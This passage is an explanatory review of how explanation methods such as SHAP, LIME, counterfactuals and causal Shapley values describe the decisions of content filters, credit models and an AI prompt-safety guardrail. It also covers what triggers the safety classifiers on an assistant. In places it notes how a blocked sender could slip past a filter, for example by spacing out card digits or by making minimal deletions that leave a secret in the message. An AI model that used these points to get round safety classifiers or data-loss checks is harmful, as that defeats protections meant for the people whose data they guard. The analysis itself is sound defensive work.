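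Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to the explanations. A faithful explanation must describe the classifier accurately, but a list of numbers can be read as several different descriptions. One reader may take it as a prediction of how the score will change, another may take it as a ranking, and a third may look only at the top entries. Highlighted words are ambiguous too, since they could be either necessary or sufficient for the classifier's decision.

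A test therefore has to settle the claim, and Shanklin and colleagues divide this into three choices:

- The *comparisons* are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the classifier.
- The *assessment* is the rule for what counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large fall in the score or a correct prediction of the fall.
- The *aggregation* is the way of combining the results into one number, usually an average and sometimes a correlation.

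They rewrote eight published measures in these terms, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The measures disagree even when calculated without error. This is good evidence that they are not imperfect readings of one underlying quantity, since better measurement would then bring them closer together.

Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the eight measures share one standard of accuracy, because all of them evaluate an explanation using the model's scores. This part of the argument is weaker, since their framework includes only measures of that kind. The framework excludes tests that retrain the model without certain features, and someone who thinks an explanation must match a network's internal computation would not accept the shared standard.

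They conclude that a tester should choose a measure that suits the explanation's use. The sender of a blocked message could delete one or more items and send the rest, so a suitable test for that use would be whether the explanation correctly predicts which of these shortened messages would pass.

### Choosing the reasons for a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues tried out their account on the reasons that US lenders must give for refusing credit. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to choose these reasons when the lender uses a complex model. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It has four steps:

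1. Choose a reference applicant whom the bank would approve.
2. Calculate how much higher the refused applicant's log-odds of default are than the reference applicant's.
3. Divide this difference among the factors by the Shapley value, using the reference applicant's values for factors that have not yet joined.
4. Report the factors with the largest shares.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers with ten variables. Their neural network refused anyone with a predicted default risk above 25%. The reference applicant was at the 75th percentile on every variable, with length of credit history reversed so that higher values meant a shorter history, and had a predicted risk of 1.6%. One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 29.4%, which is 3.24 higher in log-odds than the reference applicant's. A short credit history accounted for 1.93 of this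 difference, or about 60%, and credit inquiries in the past year accounted for 1.01, or 31%.

A second applicant had a risk of 85.8% and a record of late payments, which the model measured with three closely related variables. These received 1.85, 1.71 and 0.98, and credit history received 1.57, so a notice with room for two reasons would have given late payment twice. When Nair and colleagues treated the three variables as one factor, late payment received 4.48 and credit history 1.79, and the notice would have given both. Grouping also avoids running the model on improbable applicants, such as one with a large overdue sum but no late accounts, for whom its predictions are unreliable.

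Shanklin and colleagues first question the choice of reference. A refusal notice explains why the bank did not approve the application, so they favour a reference close to the approval limit. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their demonstration uses a reference at 1.6%, far below the 25% limit. Nair and colleagues had considered using the nearest approvable point, but warned that it differs between applicants, which makes it harder to explain to customers, and that the model's boundary is an estimate.

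Even among references near the pass mark, the choice of reference can change which factor counts most against the same applicant under the same model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026; Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper) describes a simulated applicant with a recent serious delinquency who uses 53% of their available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the applicant's largest disadvantage is the delinquency. Compared with passing applicants whose payment histories are more like the applicant's own, the largest disadvantage is revolving credit use, which averages 27% in that group.

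Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish a factor's share of the score from the information it provides about default. Suppose applicants with a certain record default 10% of the time, and learning one applicant's use of revolving credit raises the estimate to 20%, which adds 0.81 to the log-odds. This helps an analyst assess risk, but Sudjianto and Burakov don't regard it as a reason for refusing the applicant, because it doesn't compare the applicant with anyone who passed.

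The second question is how to treat joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant for whom a short credit history and use of a large share of the available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
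| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the credit bureau had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. These notices are meant partly to help applicants find errors and improve their record.

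Nair and colleagues can reply that the Shapley value counts the joint effect only once, whereas the last column counts it twice. A notice based on that column would name credit history and utilisation, but correcting both would lower the log-odds by only 4, less than the 5.5 from correcting late payments and inquiries. Correcting late payments and either credit history or utilisation would lower the log-odds by 7, the most of any pair, but neither ranking puts those two factors at the top.

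Shanklin and colleagues also point out that ranking by single corrections fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears on the list. They conclude that a bank using the Shapley ranking has to justify it. The rules require the principal reasons but don't specify how to rank factors that act jointly.

A filter that lists items for the sender to remove has the same problem, unless it tests combinations of deletions and reports the smallest one that lets the message through.

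### SHAP and LIME on house prices and wine

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested explanations without needing to know the correct contributions. They used metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester runs the program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs differ as they should.

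They used two public datasets, one of house prices in California (8 features) and one of quality ratings for red wine (11 features). For each, they trained 85 models and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They then explained 50 test inputs with SHAP and LIME, shifted individual features by a fixed amount, and checked five relations. The table shows how often each one failed:

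| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
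| Shifting a feature with almost no contribution changes little | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features move the prediction in proportion to their contributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The lists were much better at separating the most important feature from the least important one than at giving correct proportions. Across all features, the correlation between the size of the contribution and the size of the effect was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the house data, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on the wine data. Random lists would have a correlation of about zero. A reader can reasonably trust that the top entry matters more than the bottom one, but an entry of 0.4 may not matter twice as much as one of 0.2.

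A correct explanation can fail a test, as Spieker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a score is 0.2 × a + 0.1 × b, and an input is 1 unit above average on a and 4 units above average on b. SHAP's contributions are 0.2 for a and 0.4 for b, which exactly account for the score's difference from the average. But shifting each feature by one unit changes the score by 0.2 for a and only 0.1 for b, so the explanation fails the first and last relations. Some of the failures may therefore come from testing SHAP for something it isn't designed to measure, as in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

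The third relation applied to few cases. SHAP gave two models different top features in 10% to 12% of comparisons, and in most of these the models' sensitivities did not show a corresponding difference. Spieker and colleagues suspect that the differences in top features often come from the explanation method rather than the models. LIME almost always gave every model the same top feature. One feature may dominate, or LIME may miss differences between the models, and the tests can't distinguish these possibilities.

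Both datasets consist of numbers, and every model that passed the accuracy limit was built from decision trees, so the failure rates can't be assumed to apply to filters that read text.

### Features inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP to the internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, instead of to the words in its input. They extracted 32,768 features from one layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained two small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.

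SHAP divided each probe's score among the features. To find out what the features did in GPT-2, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed them one at a time and measured how far the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved. They compared the two sets of results for 116 features:

| Probe | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
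| Neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

SHAP identified influential features only weakly. It showed no detectable ability to identify whether those features raised or lowered the classifier's score, since neither figure for direction differs reliably from zero. These figures come from contributions averaged over many sentences. SHAP's contributions for individual sentences did better on direction, but the correlations were still only about 0.1.

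For the neural-network probe, SHAP and two other explanation methods agreed with one another much more than any of them did with the measured effects. Their correlations with each other ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. An operator who gets similar lists from three methods therefore has little evidence that the lists are right.

In another experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They tested whether SHAP gave higher ranks to features whose activity had changed than to other features, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions, possibly because a deletion changes many features slightly instead of a few strongly.

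SHAP explained the probes, while the effects were measured in GPT-2, so these results don't show that SHAP misdescribes the classifier it is applied to. For the linear probe, SHAP's contributions are exact, so the mismatch must come from elsewhere, such as differences between the probe and the language model or the choice of the two test words. If an operator trains a probe on a language model's internal features, an explanation of the probe's score may be a poor guide to the language model. Rudin describes this danger for second models in general.

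### Highlighted words in unsafe prompts

LEG, the filter introduced in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and highlights the words that justify the label. One neural network processes the prompt and feeds two small classifiers, one that labels the prompt and one that selects the words to highlight. The design doesn't require the first classifier to rely on the words that the second one highlights, so the explanations have to be tested for faithfulness.

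The word labels used in training came from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. LEG's developers asked it both why a prompt was safe and why the same prompt was unsafe. They used its answers only if it rejected the false premise, and kept the words that appeared in both.

They ran two kinds of test. The first measured agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels on prompts that LEG had not seen. The second measured whether the decision depends on the highlighted words, by masking the top one, two or three and classifying the prompt again. Both use the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the unsafe items and wrongly flags few safe ones. The figures below are for the largest version of LEG, trained and tested on the same dataset:

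| Test | AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with word labels: LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| Agreement with word labels: SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Agreement with word labels: LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| LEG's prompt classification: nothing masked | 87.8 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| LEG's prompt classification: top word masked | 66.1 | 83.9 | 70.9 |
| LEG's prompt classification: top three words masked | 37.8 | 77.7 | 56.8 |

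The agreement test is weak evidence of faithfulness. It compares the highlighted words with those that another model labeled unsafe. LEG was trained on such labels, but the classifier that SHAP and LIME explained was not. If a harmless word affected that classifier's score, a faithful explanation would highlight the word and do worse on the test.

The masking test measures faithfulness and is a form of comprehensiveness. On AEGIS 2.0, masking three highlighted words cut the score by more than half, so LEG's decisions depended heavily on those words. On WildGuardMix, the score fell by only about 10 points, so LEG still recognised most unsafe prompts without them. A sender who deleted every highlighted word from such a prompt would often be blocked again.

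The masking results cover only the words that LEG highlighted. Without matching figures for random words or for the words that SHAP ranks highest, they don't show that LEG's highlights are more faithful than the alternatives.

### From correct numbers to a misleading display

All these tests examine only the contributions or highlights. A person affected by a decision may instead see a sentence or summary based on them, and writing it can introduce errors.

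In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-scoring system that generates written explanations of its risk ratings. They trained it on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, averaged the feature contributions from SHAP and LIME, and passed the four largest to phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt also included the applicant's details, the risk rating, and instructions to write two or three sentences naming at least three features and describing how they changed the risk.

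They checked the text for one applicant, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system predicted a 94% risk of default.

| Factor | Contribution | Effect according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | +0.118 | Raises risk |
| Loan for a venture | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
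| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

The text reversed the direction of three factors and left out the largest one. An applicant who believed it might have changed the purpose of the loan, when the obvious problem was borrowing a full year's income. Age was not among the four factors that phi-2 was supposed to explain.

Pratama and Tseng think phi-2's existing associations about credit overrode the numbers. This could explain the venture loan, but not the income, since associating high incomes with safety would have led to the correct answer. A simpler explanation is that phi-2 started from the high rating and presented every factor it mentioned as a reason for it.

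As Pratama and Tseng stress, one case can't establish how often such errors happen, and phi-2 is far weaker than current language models. But the case does show that limiting the prompt to calculated factors isn't enough to prevent errors. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically that the finished text mentions only supplied factors, that each stated direction matches the sign of the factor's contribution, and that the largest contribution appears. The text about this applicant would have failed all three checks. When any check fails, they recommend that the system use a fixed template instead.

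The checks can only compare the text with the contributions, which also had problems. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across the dataset but ordered them differently, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh for SHAP. On average, the four factors passed to phi-2 accounted for only 72% of the total size of an applicant's contributions, so even accurate text would have left out the rest.

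A display can also mislead when every item on it is true. Microsoft Purview's insider risk tool alerts investigators when an employee's activity suggests that data may be leaving the organisation. Beside each alert, a tab called "All risk factors" summarises the employee's risky behaviour, such as frequent uploads, transfers to forbidden domains or unusual activity. Microsoft's *Analyze alert context with the All risk factors tab* warns that these signals might not be the reason for the alert. For example, an employee's access to priority content may trigger an alert while the tab highlights unrelated risky browsing.

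The tab can include events that the organisation has excluded from scoring. An administrator might exclude image files, but an image file can still appear if the employee used it in an apparent attempt to disguise data. This context helps an investigator judge how serious an alert is. But an investigator who mistook the tab for an explanation of the alert could question the employee about browsing unrelated to it. Checking that each listed event happened would not reveal the mistake. Microsoft tells investigators to look first at the activity in the alert summary.

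## Whether a large contribution is a cause of the block

Suppose a company's filter blocks an invitation to a team lunch because it mentions "Heron", the code name of a confidential project. The explanation gives the name by far the largest contribution. If the sender asks whether the name caused the block, the question could mean three different things:

- Did the classifier respond to the word "Heron"?
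- Would the invitation have gone through without it?
- Does mentioning Heron have anything to do with a leak?

For this invitation, the answers are probably yes, yes and no. An additive explanation is mainly evidence about what the classifier responded to, and even that evidence depends on how the method removes features. Sarpong and Commey warn that contributions describe causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state, and that confusing contributions with causal effects often leads people to misread explanations of high-stakes decisions.

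### Observing a feature and setting it

Suppose a company's software prints the heading "Customer record" above every account number, and the heading appears nowhere else. Both occur in 20% of messages. The filter scores a message 1 if it contains an account number and 0 if it doesn't, and doesn't use the heading.

Anyone who sees the heading in a message can infer that the message also contains an account number and will score 1. But typing the heading into a message without an account number leaves the score at 0. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that an explanation of a classifier should depend on what happens when somebody sets a feature, rather than on what one can infer from observing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls setting a feature an *intervention*.

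The two ways of drawing removed features from real messages correspond to this distinction. Conditional Shapley values draw them given the features that stay, and interventional ones draw them independently. For a message with both the account number and the heading, the average scores are:

| Features known | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Account number | 1 | 1 |
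| Heading | 1 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the conditional averages, whichever feature comes first raises the score from 0.2 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.4. With the interventional averages, the heading adds nothing in either order, so the account number gets 0.8 and the heading gets 0. In both explanations, the contributions and the starting score of 0.2 add up to 1.

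Janzing and colleagues use the same example with features that occur half of the time. The result seems to violate the Shapley value's rule that a feature which never adds anything gets no credit. They explain that the rule applies to the averages in the table, not to the classifier. In the conditional column, adding the heading changes the average, so the heading gets credit even though the filter doesn't use it.

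Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defined SHAP with conditional averages. It approximated them with averages that treat the features as independent, but only because those were easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues think this approximation is the right definition, and they warn against "improving" the software by replacing it.

The conditional method cannot distinguish the original filter from one that adds 0.5 for the account number and 0.5 for the heading, because the two filters give every real message the same score. The conditional values are 0.4 and 0.4 for both filters, while the interventional values are 0.4 and 0.4 for the new filter and 0.8 and 0 for the original. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses a similar pair of examples to distinguish *functional* relevance, where the classifier uses a feature, from *statistical* relevance, where the feature adds information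 to what the others provide. The new filter uses both features, but neither adds information once the other is known.

### Inputs that never occur

To calculate the 0.2 for the heading, the interventional method has to score messages that contain the heading but no account number, and the company has never had such a message. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, object that a model's output has little practical relevance for implausible combinations of features that were absent from its training data. They credit the point to Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), whose *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* introduced methods for estimating conditional values.

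*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes census data in which the method could combine "never married" with "husband" in one record. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) explains more generally that splicing parts of two records together usually breaks the constraints that real records obey.

In one simulation with ten features, Aas and colleagues found that the usual SHAP method had an average error of 1.18, which their best method reduced to 0.20. They also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 measures of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, a group of related measures was the largest reason for a high risk under their method, but the largest reason for a low risk under the usual method.

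These results show that the method calculates conditional values accurately, but they don't settle the dispute, because the simulation counted those values as the correct ones. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation, showing only that their method calculates interventional values accurately. They used linear models and took the correct contribution to be a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the interventional value.

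The filter in the example shows more clearly what is at stake. Consider any filter that gives a message 1 if it has both features and 0 if it has neither. Let a be the score of a message with only the account number, and b the score of one with only the heading. The interventional contributions are then

account number = 0.4 × (1 + a − b)

heading = 0.4 × (1 − a + b).

The original filter has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives 0.8 and 0. So the way credit is divided depends entirely on two kinds of message that have never occurred. If the filter is a neural network, a and b could be accidents of training, which is a good reason to worry about the method.

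But a sender who deletes the heading creates a message with only the account number, which scores a, and a sender who deletes the account number gets b. These supposedly irrelevant scores are the ones that matter to somebody editing a blocked message. The objection is weaker for message filters than for records about people, because a sender can separate two pieces of text that have always appeared together, while a person in a census can't be a husband who has never married. It still applies when the method fills gaps with text from unrelated messages, since this creates combinations that no sender would write.

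Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, sides with Janzing and colleagues. Rozenfeld concedes that the interventional method can produce impossible people, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, but considers this a practical problem that better data or models can partly fix. Rozenfeld considers the conditional method's fault more basic. With two features, its values average two causal explanations, one in which the first feature produces the second and one in which the second produces the first. In the example, the account number gets 0.8 and the heading 0 if the number produces the heading, and the reverse if the heading produces the number. Each therefore gets an average of 0.4, although the software works in only one direction.

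Rozenfeld concludes that nobody should use the conditional method when features are correlated. This goes too far if the reader only wants to know what a feature indicates about the likely score. But it is wrong to read the heading's 0.4 as an effect on the filter.

### Where the features come from

Janzing and colleagues treat each input as something that one can set directly, and ignore how the features arise. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, include the causes of the features as well. They define the value of a set S of features as

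v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Here "do" means that somebody sets the features in S to their values in the message, and the other features then respond as they would in the world. The result depends on why the account number and the heading occur together:

| Reason they occur together | Account number | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| The account number makes the software print the heading | 0.8 | 0 |
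| Choosing the heading makes the software insert the account number | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| An export command produces both | 0.8 | 0 |
| Each can produce the other | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The company's records would look the same in all four cases, so we can't tell from data on messages alone which row is right. Where the heading gets 0.4, its whole effect is *indirect*, because the heading changes the score only by changing whether there is an account number. Interventional values can represent only direct effects.

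"Asymmetric Shapley values" proposes another way to use causal knowledge, by considering only orders in which causes come before their effects. If choosing the heading makes the software insert the account number, the heading gets the full 0.8 and the account number gets 0. Crediting only the origin of the problem might suit a company that wants to redesign its templates.

Heskes and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October 2012 with one in December, both at about 13°C and with similar predictions. The interventional values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. The causal values also gave credit to the season, since 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

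The method needs causal information that the classifier can't provide. The user has to put groups of features in causal order, for example the season before the weather, and know whether features in the same group influence one another or share a hidden cause. Heskes and colleagues ask only for this partial knowledge because they think a complete causal model is hardly realistic, but even partial knowledge would be difficult to specify for the words of an email. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues excluded causal versions from their comparison of Shapley methods for fraud detection because these versions need generative models or assumptions that often don't suit fast production systems.

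A causal Shapley value of zero also doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a feature can raise the score in some combinations and lower it in others, so its effects cancel out in the average. They know of no evidence on how often this happens.

For a blocked message, the choice between the two methods depends on whether the sender would change the finished email or the template. Deleting the heading from a finished email doesn't delete the account number, so the interventional values are right for a sender who edits the text. If the sender instead chooses a different heading in the template, the software may no longer insert the number, and the causal values describe the effect better.

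### The smallest edit that gets a message through

A counterfactual explanation answers the sender's practical question directly by describing a change that would have led to a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2017) argued for such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time without having to understand the classifier.

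They find a counterfactual by searching for an altered input x′ that is close to the original x and has a score close to a target y′. In symbols, the search minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first part penalises scores far from the target y′, and d measures how much the input has changed. The search increases λ until the score is close enough to y′. For numerical features, d is the sum of the changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. This favours solutions that change only a few features.

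An operator can try deleting items from a blocked message. A program deletes each item alone, then each pair, and so on, until a shortened version passes. With ten removable items, testing every single item and every pair takes 55 runs of the classifier. The operator can use contributions to choose which items to try first, but they can be misleading when features act jointly, as in the refused-loan example.

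There are often several minimal edits, meaning edits from which the sender can't leave out any deletion. The message from the three-detector example had a total of 1.075 before the cap and passes below 0.70. If the sender can delete individual addresses, there are two kinds of minimal edit:

| Deleted | Score left | Still in the message |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | 0.575 | API key, three addresses |
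| API key and any one address | 0.6875 | Private key, two addresses |

The second row covers three different edits, since any of the addresses will do. Which edit is smallest depends on how one measures size. Deleting the private key removes only one item, but a private key usually has hundreds of characters, many more than an API key and an address together. A program that minimises deleted characters would therefore recommend an edit that leaves the private key in.

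Either edit lowers the score enough for the message to pass, but the message is still unsafe because it contains a secret. To remove the serious risk, the sender has to delete both keys, which leaves a score of 0.225 from the addresses. A search for the smallest edit wouldn't find that edit, since it stops as soon as the score is below the threshold.

Other edits lower the score without removing any information. A sender could put spaces between the digits of a card number so that the detector doesn't recognise it. Wachter and colleagues noted that counterfactuals are closely related to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. An operator can reduce this problem by limiting the search to deleting or replacing whole sensitive items, and by checking separately that no secret remains.

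Researchers use the term *recourse* for a change that the affected person can make. In lending, the main difficulty is feasibility. An applicant can't raise their income overnight, and a new job might also shorten their record of steady employment. Heskes and colleagues criticise counterfactual methods for ignoring such side effects. A sender can delete an account number in seconds, so feasibility matters less for messages than whether the edit removes what the filter is meant to stop.

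Sometimes no suitable edit exists. Anthropic states that the safety checks on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 are intentionally broad and cover a large fraction of the biology questions it considers *dual-use* (useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes). These include questions about drug design. A chemist with such a question may be unable to get an answer from those models without changing the subject or disguising the question, in which case the useful advice is to use another model.

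### Two features that are each enough

The either-enough filter, one of the three with the same Shapley explanation, still blocks a message containing a customer name and an account number if the sender deletes only one of them. A common test of causation, which courts also use, is whether the outcome would have happened without the suspected cause (the "but-for" test). By this test, neither item caused the block, even though the filter would have allowed the message if the sender had deleted both.

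Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and theories of *actual causation* try to deal with it. These theories are about which facts caused a particular outcome, rather than what tends to cause outcomes of that kind. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential definition in 2005. Roughly, a fact is a cause if it would have made a difference under some permitted change to the other facts. If the message had no account number, whether the filter blocked it would depend on the name, so the name counts as a cause. The account number counts as a cause for the same reason.

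Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that other facts can be held fixed only as they actually were. The account number was in the message, so the name no longer counts as a cause by itself. The cause is now the name and the account number together, and each is part of it. This version is more useful for a notice to the sender because it identifies what the sender has to remove. The notice could read: "Either the customer name or the account number is enough for a block, so please remove both."

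Hana Chockler and Halpern also proposed a measure of *responsibility* in 2004. A feature's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the feature makes a difference. The results for the three filters are:

| Feature | Shapley contribution, all filters | Responsibility, both-needed | Responsibility, either-enough | Responsibility, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
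| Customer name | 0.3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Account number | 0.3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Destination | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sender can tell from these numbers, but not from the contributions, whether deleting one item would be enough. A responsibility of 1 means it would, and 1/2 means one other change has to come first. The numbers don't add up to the score, so they can't replace an additive explanation for someone who wants to know how the score arose. They are also harder to calculate for a long message, since finding k requires testing combinations of changes.

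A related problem arises when one check runs before another. Suppose a firewall uses the OWASP Core Rule Set's option to block on headers alone, and a web request contains an attack in both its headers and its body. The headers caused the block, because the firewall never examined the body. But if the sender corrects only the headers, the firewall will block the request again because of the body.

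Halpern's revised definition correctly counts the headers, and not the body, as a cause. It allows one to hold fixed the fact that no body rule matched, and the request would then have passed without the attack in the headers. A complete notice would give this cause and also warn the sender that the firewall hasn't checked the rest of the request. Because part of a request may be unchecked, a correct account of what caused a block may not be enough to get the next attempt through.

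### Words that merely accompany a leak

A *proxy* is a feature that a classifier uses as a stand-in for something else. The name "Heron" may get a high score because, in past messages, it usually appeared alongside confidential files. Suppose the filter can't read attachments, adds 0.8 for the name, and blocks at 0.7. It treats the following two messages alike:

| Message | With "Heron" | Without "Heron" | Actual risk |
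|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to the team's lunch | Blocked | Allowed | None |
| Email to a competitor with the project's plans attached | Blocked | Allowed | Serious |

The explanation assigns the name a contribution of 0.8 in both cases and describes the filter correctly. Deleting the name would get each message through. But the invitation had no risk to remove, and deleting the name from the other message would let the plans leave the company.

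Interventional values can't show this difference. Janzing and colleagues say they are concerned only with how a program's inputs cause its output, and that they make no claim about causes outside the computer. A company that wants to know about leaks needs information about them, such as the results of past investigations.

Even with such records, an association may be misleading. Raskutti and colleagues show that an association establishes a causal effect if a feature's values were assigned at random, but employees don't mention projects at random. The company could instead compare messages that are alike in other respects. Suppose 900 of 1,000 messages that mentioned Heron had confidential files attached, and an investigation finds that the other 100 disclosed nothing. The name then predicts a leak only because it predicts the attachment, and the company would do better to check the files.

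The answer also depends on what the company is trying to protect. If the project's existence is secret, writing "Heron" to an outsider is itself a leak, though the word can still be only a proxy in an internal message.

Proxies are hard to find automatically for a reason similar to the problem with duplicate features. Raskutti and colleagues describe a formal test that counts a feature as a proxy for a protected characteristic if it provides information about that characteristic beyond what all the other features provide. Applied to confidential files, this test would miss "Heron" if the project's mailing list appeared in exactly the same messages. Neither feature would add information beyond the other, so neither would count as a proxy, even though both reveal the same thing. An auditor therefore has to test groups of related features as well as single ones.

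A feature can get a large contribution without being associated with leaks. Martin and Haufe (2026) argue in *cc-Shapley* that Shapley values calculated from data alone are unsuitable for finding relevant features, and that problems arise even with only two features. For example, a filter might estimate the amount of sensitive data in a letter by counting all its digits and subtracting those in the letterhead. If letterheads have 12 digits on average and this one has 20, the letterhead contributes −8. This contribution only corrects the total count, which includes the same 20 digits, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that a long letterhead makes a letter safer.

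### Text the user did not type

Anthropic points out that content the user didn't type can cause a block. Its checks on Fable 5 and 5.1 cover everything the model reads, including its memory, uploaded files, web search results and content from connected services.

Suppose a user uploads a security report containing attack code and types "Summarise this". A classifier that blocks at 0.5 scores the conversation 0.8, but would score it 0.1 without the file. If the operator explains only the typed words and keeps the file in the reference, the starting value is 0.8 and the words contribute nothing. A user who sees the starting value can tell that something other than the typed words raised the score. If the operator shows only the contributions, the user learns nothing about the cause. Using an empty conversation as the reference would be much more informative, because the file would then get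 a contribution of 0.7.

The typed words can also matter only in combination with the file. The report and the question "How do I run this?" might each be acceptable alone, but together they could look like preparation for an attack. Shapley values would then divide the joint effect between the user's question and the report, which someone else wrote. The user could avoid the block by removing the file or asking about something else in it, but neither value would show this.

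Earlier messages can have the same effect. Anthropic warns that a user who returns to Fable after an automatic switch to another model may trigger the checks again if the original request is still in the conversation. It says that editing the previous message often helps. The newest message could therefore be harmless, and changing it might not be enough to avoid triggering the checks.

This also complicates the search for a counterfactual. If the model searches the web again, it may find different pages, so the same message could pass on a second attempt without any edit. To test whether a word made the difference, the operator has to keep the rest of the classifier's input the same. The user usually can't do this, and may not know which search results or memories the classifier received.

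An operator could make the explanation more useful by first dividing the score among the typed message, earlier messages, files, search results and memory. Owen values allow this kind of grouping by source. The user would then know whether to reword the message, remove a file or start a new conversation. A list of the words in the typed message would be worth reading only if most of the score came from that message.

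## What explanations do to the trust of people who are blocked

Operators usually explain a block in the hope that the sender will accept it. Research on *procedural justice*, which studies how people judge the fairness of decision-making, supports this hope. Its main idea is that people follow rules more willingly if they think the authority enforces them fairly. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues applied this idea to Twitter, where they surveyed 10,487 people who had broken the rules and matched their answers with records of their behavior on the platform. The researchers want platforms to rely less on punishment and more on fair rules and a fair way of communicating decisions. On this view, giving a reason also teaches the sender a rule, which should prevent later violations.

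Sceptics argue that explanations can raise blocked senders' trust without being true or useful. Most senders can't run the classifier, so they have to judge an explanation by how plausible it sounds. An operator could therefore get them to accept a block by giving a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the score.

### Trust and warranted trust

Both views imply that giving people reasons will raise their trust, but trust is warranted only where the system is right. A good explanation would make people more willing to accept correct blocks and less willing to accept mistaken ones.

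Suppose a filter blocks 100 messages, 80 correctly and 20 by mistake. Without an explanation, half of the senders in each group accept the decision. The operator then tries two kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Correctly blocked senders who accept (of 80) | Wrongly blocked senders who accept (of 20) | All who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 4 | 64 |

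A survey that measured only trust would favour explanation A. But A also leads four more people to accept a mistake, while most wrongly blocked senders object when given B. A study can detect this difference only if it includes wrong decisions and analyses them separately.

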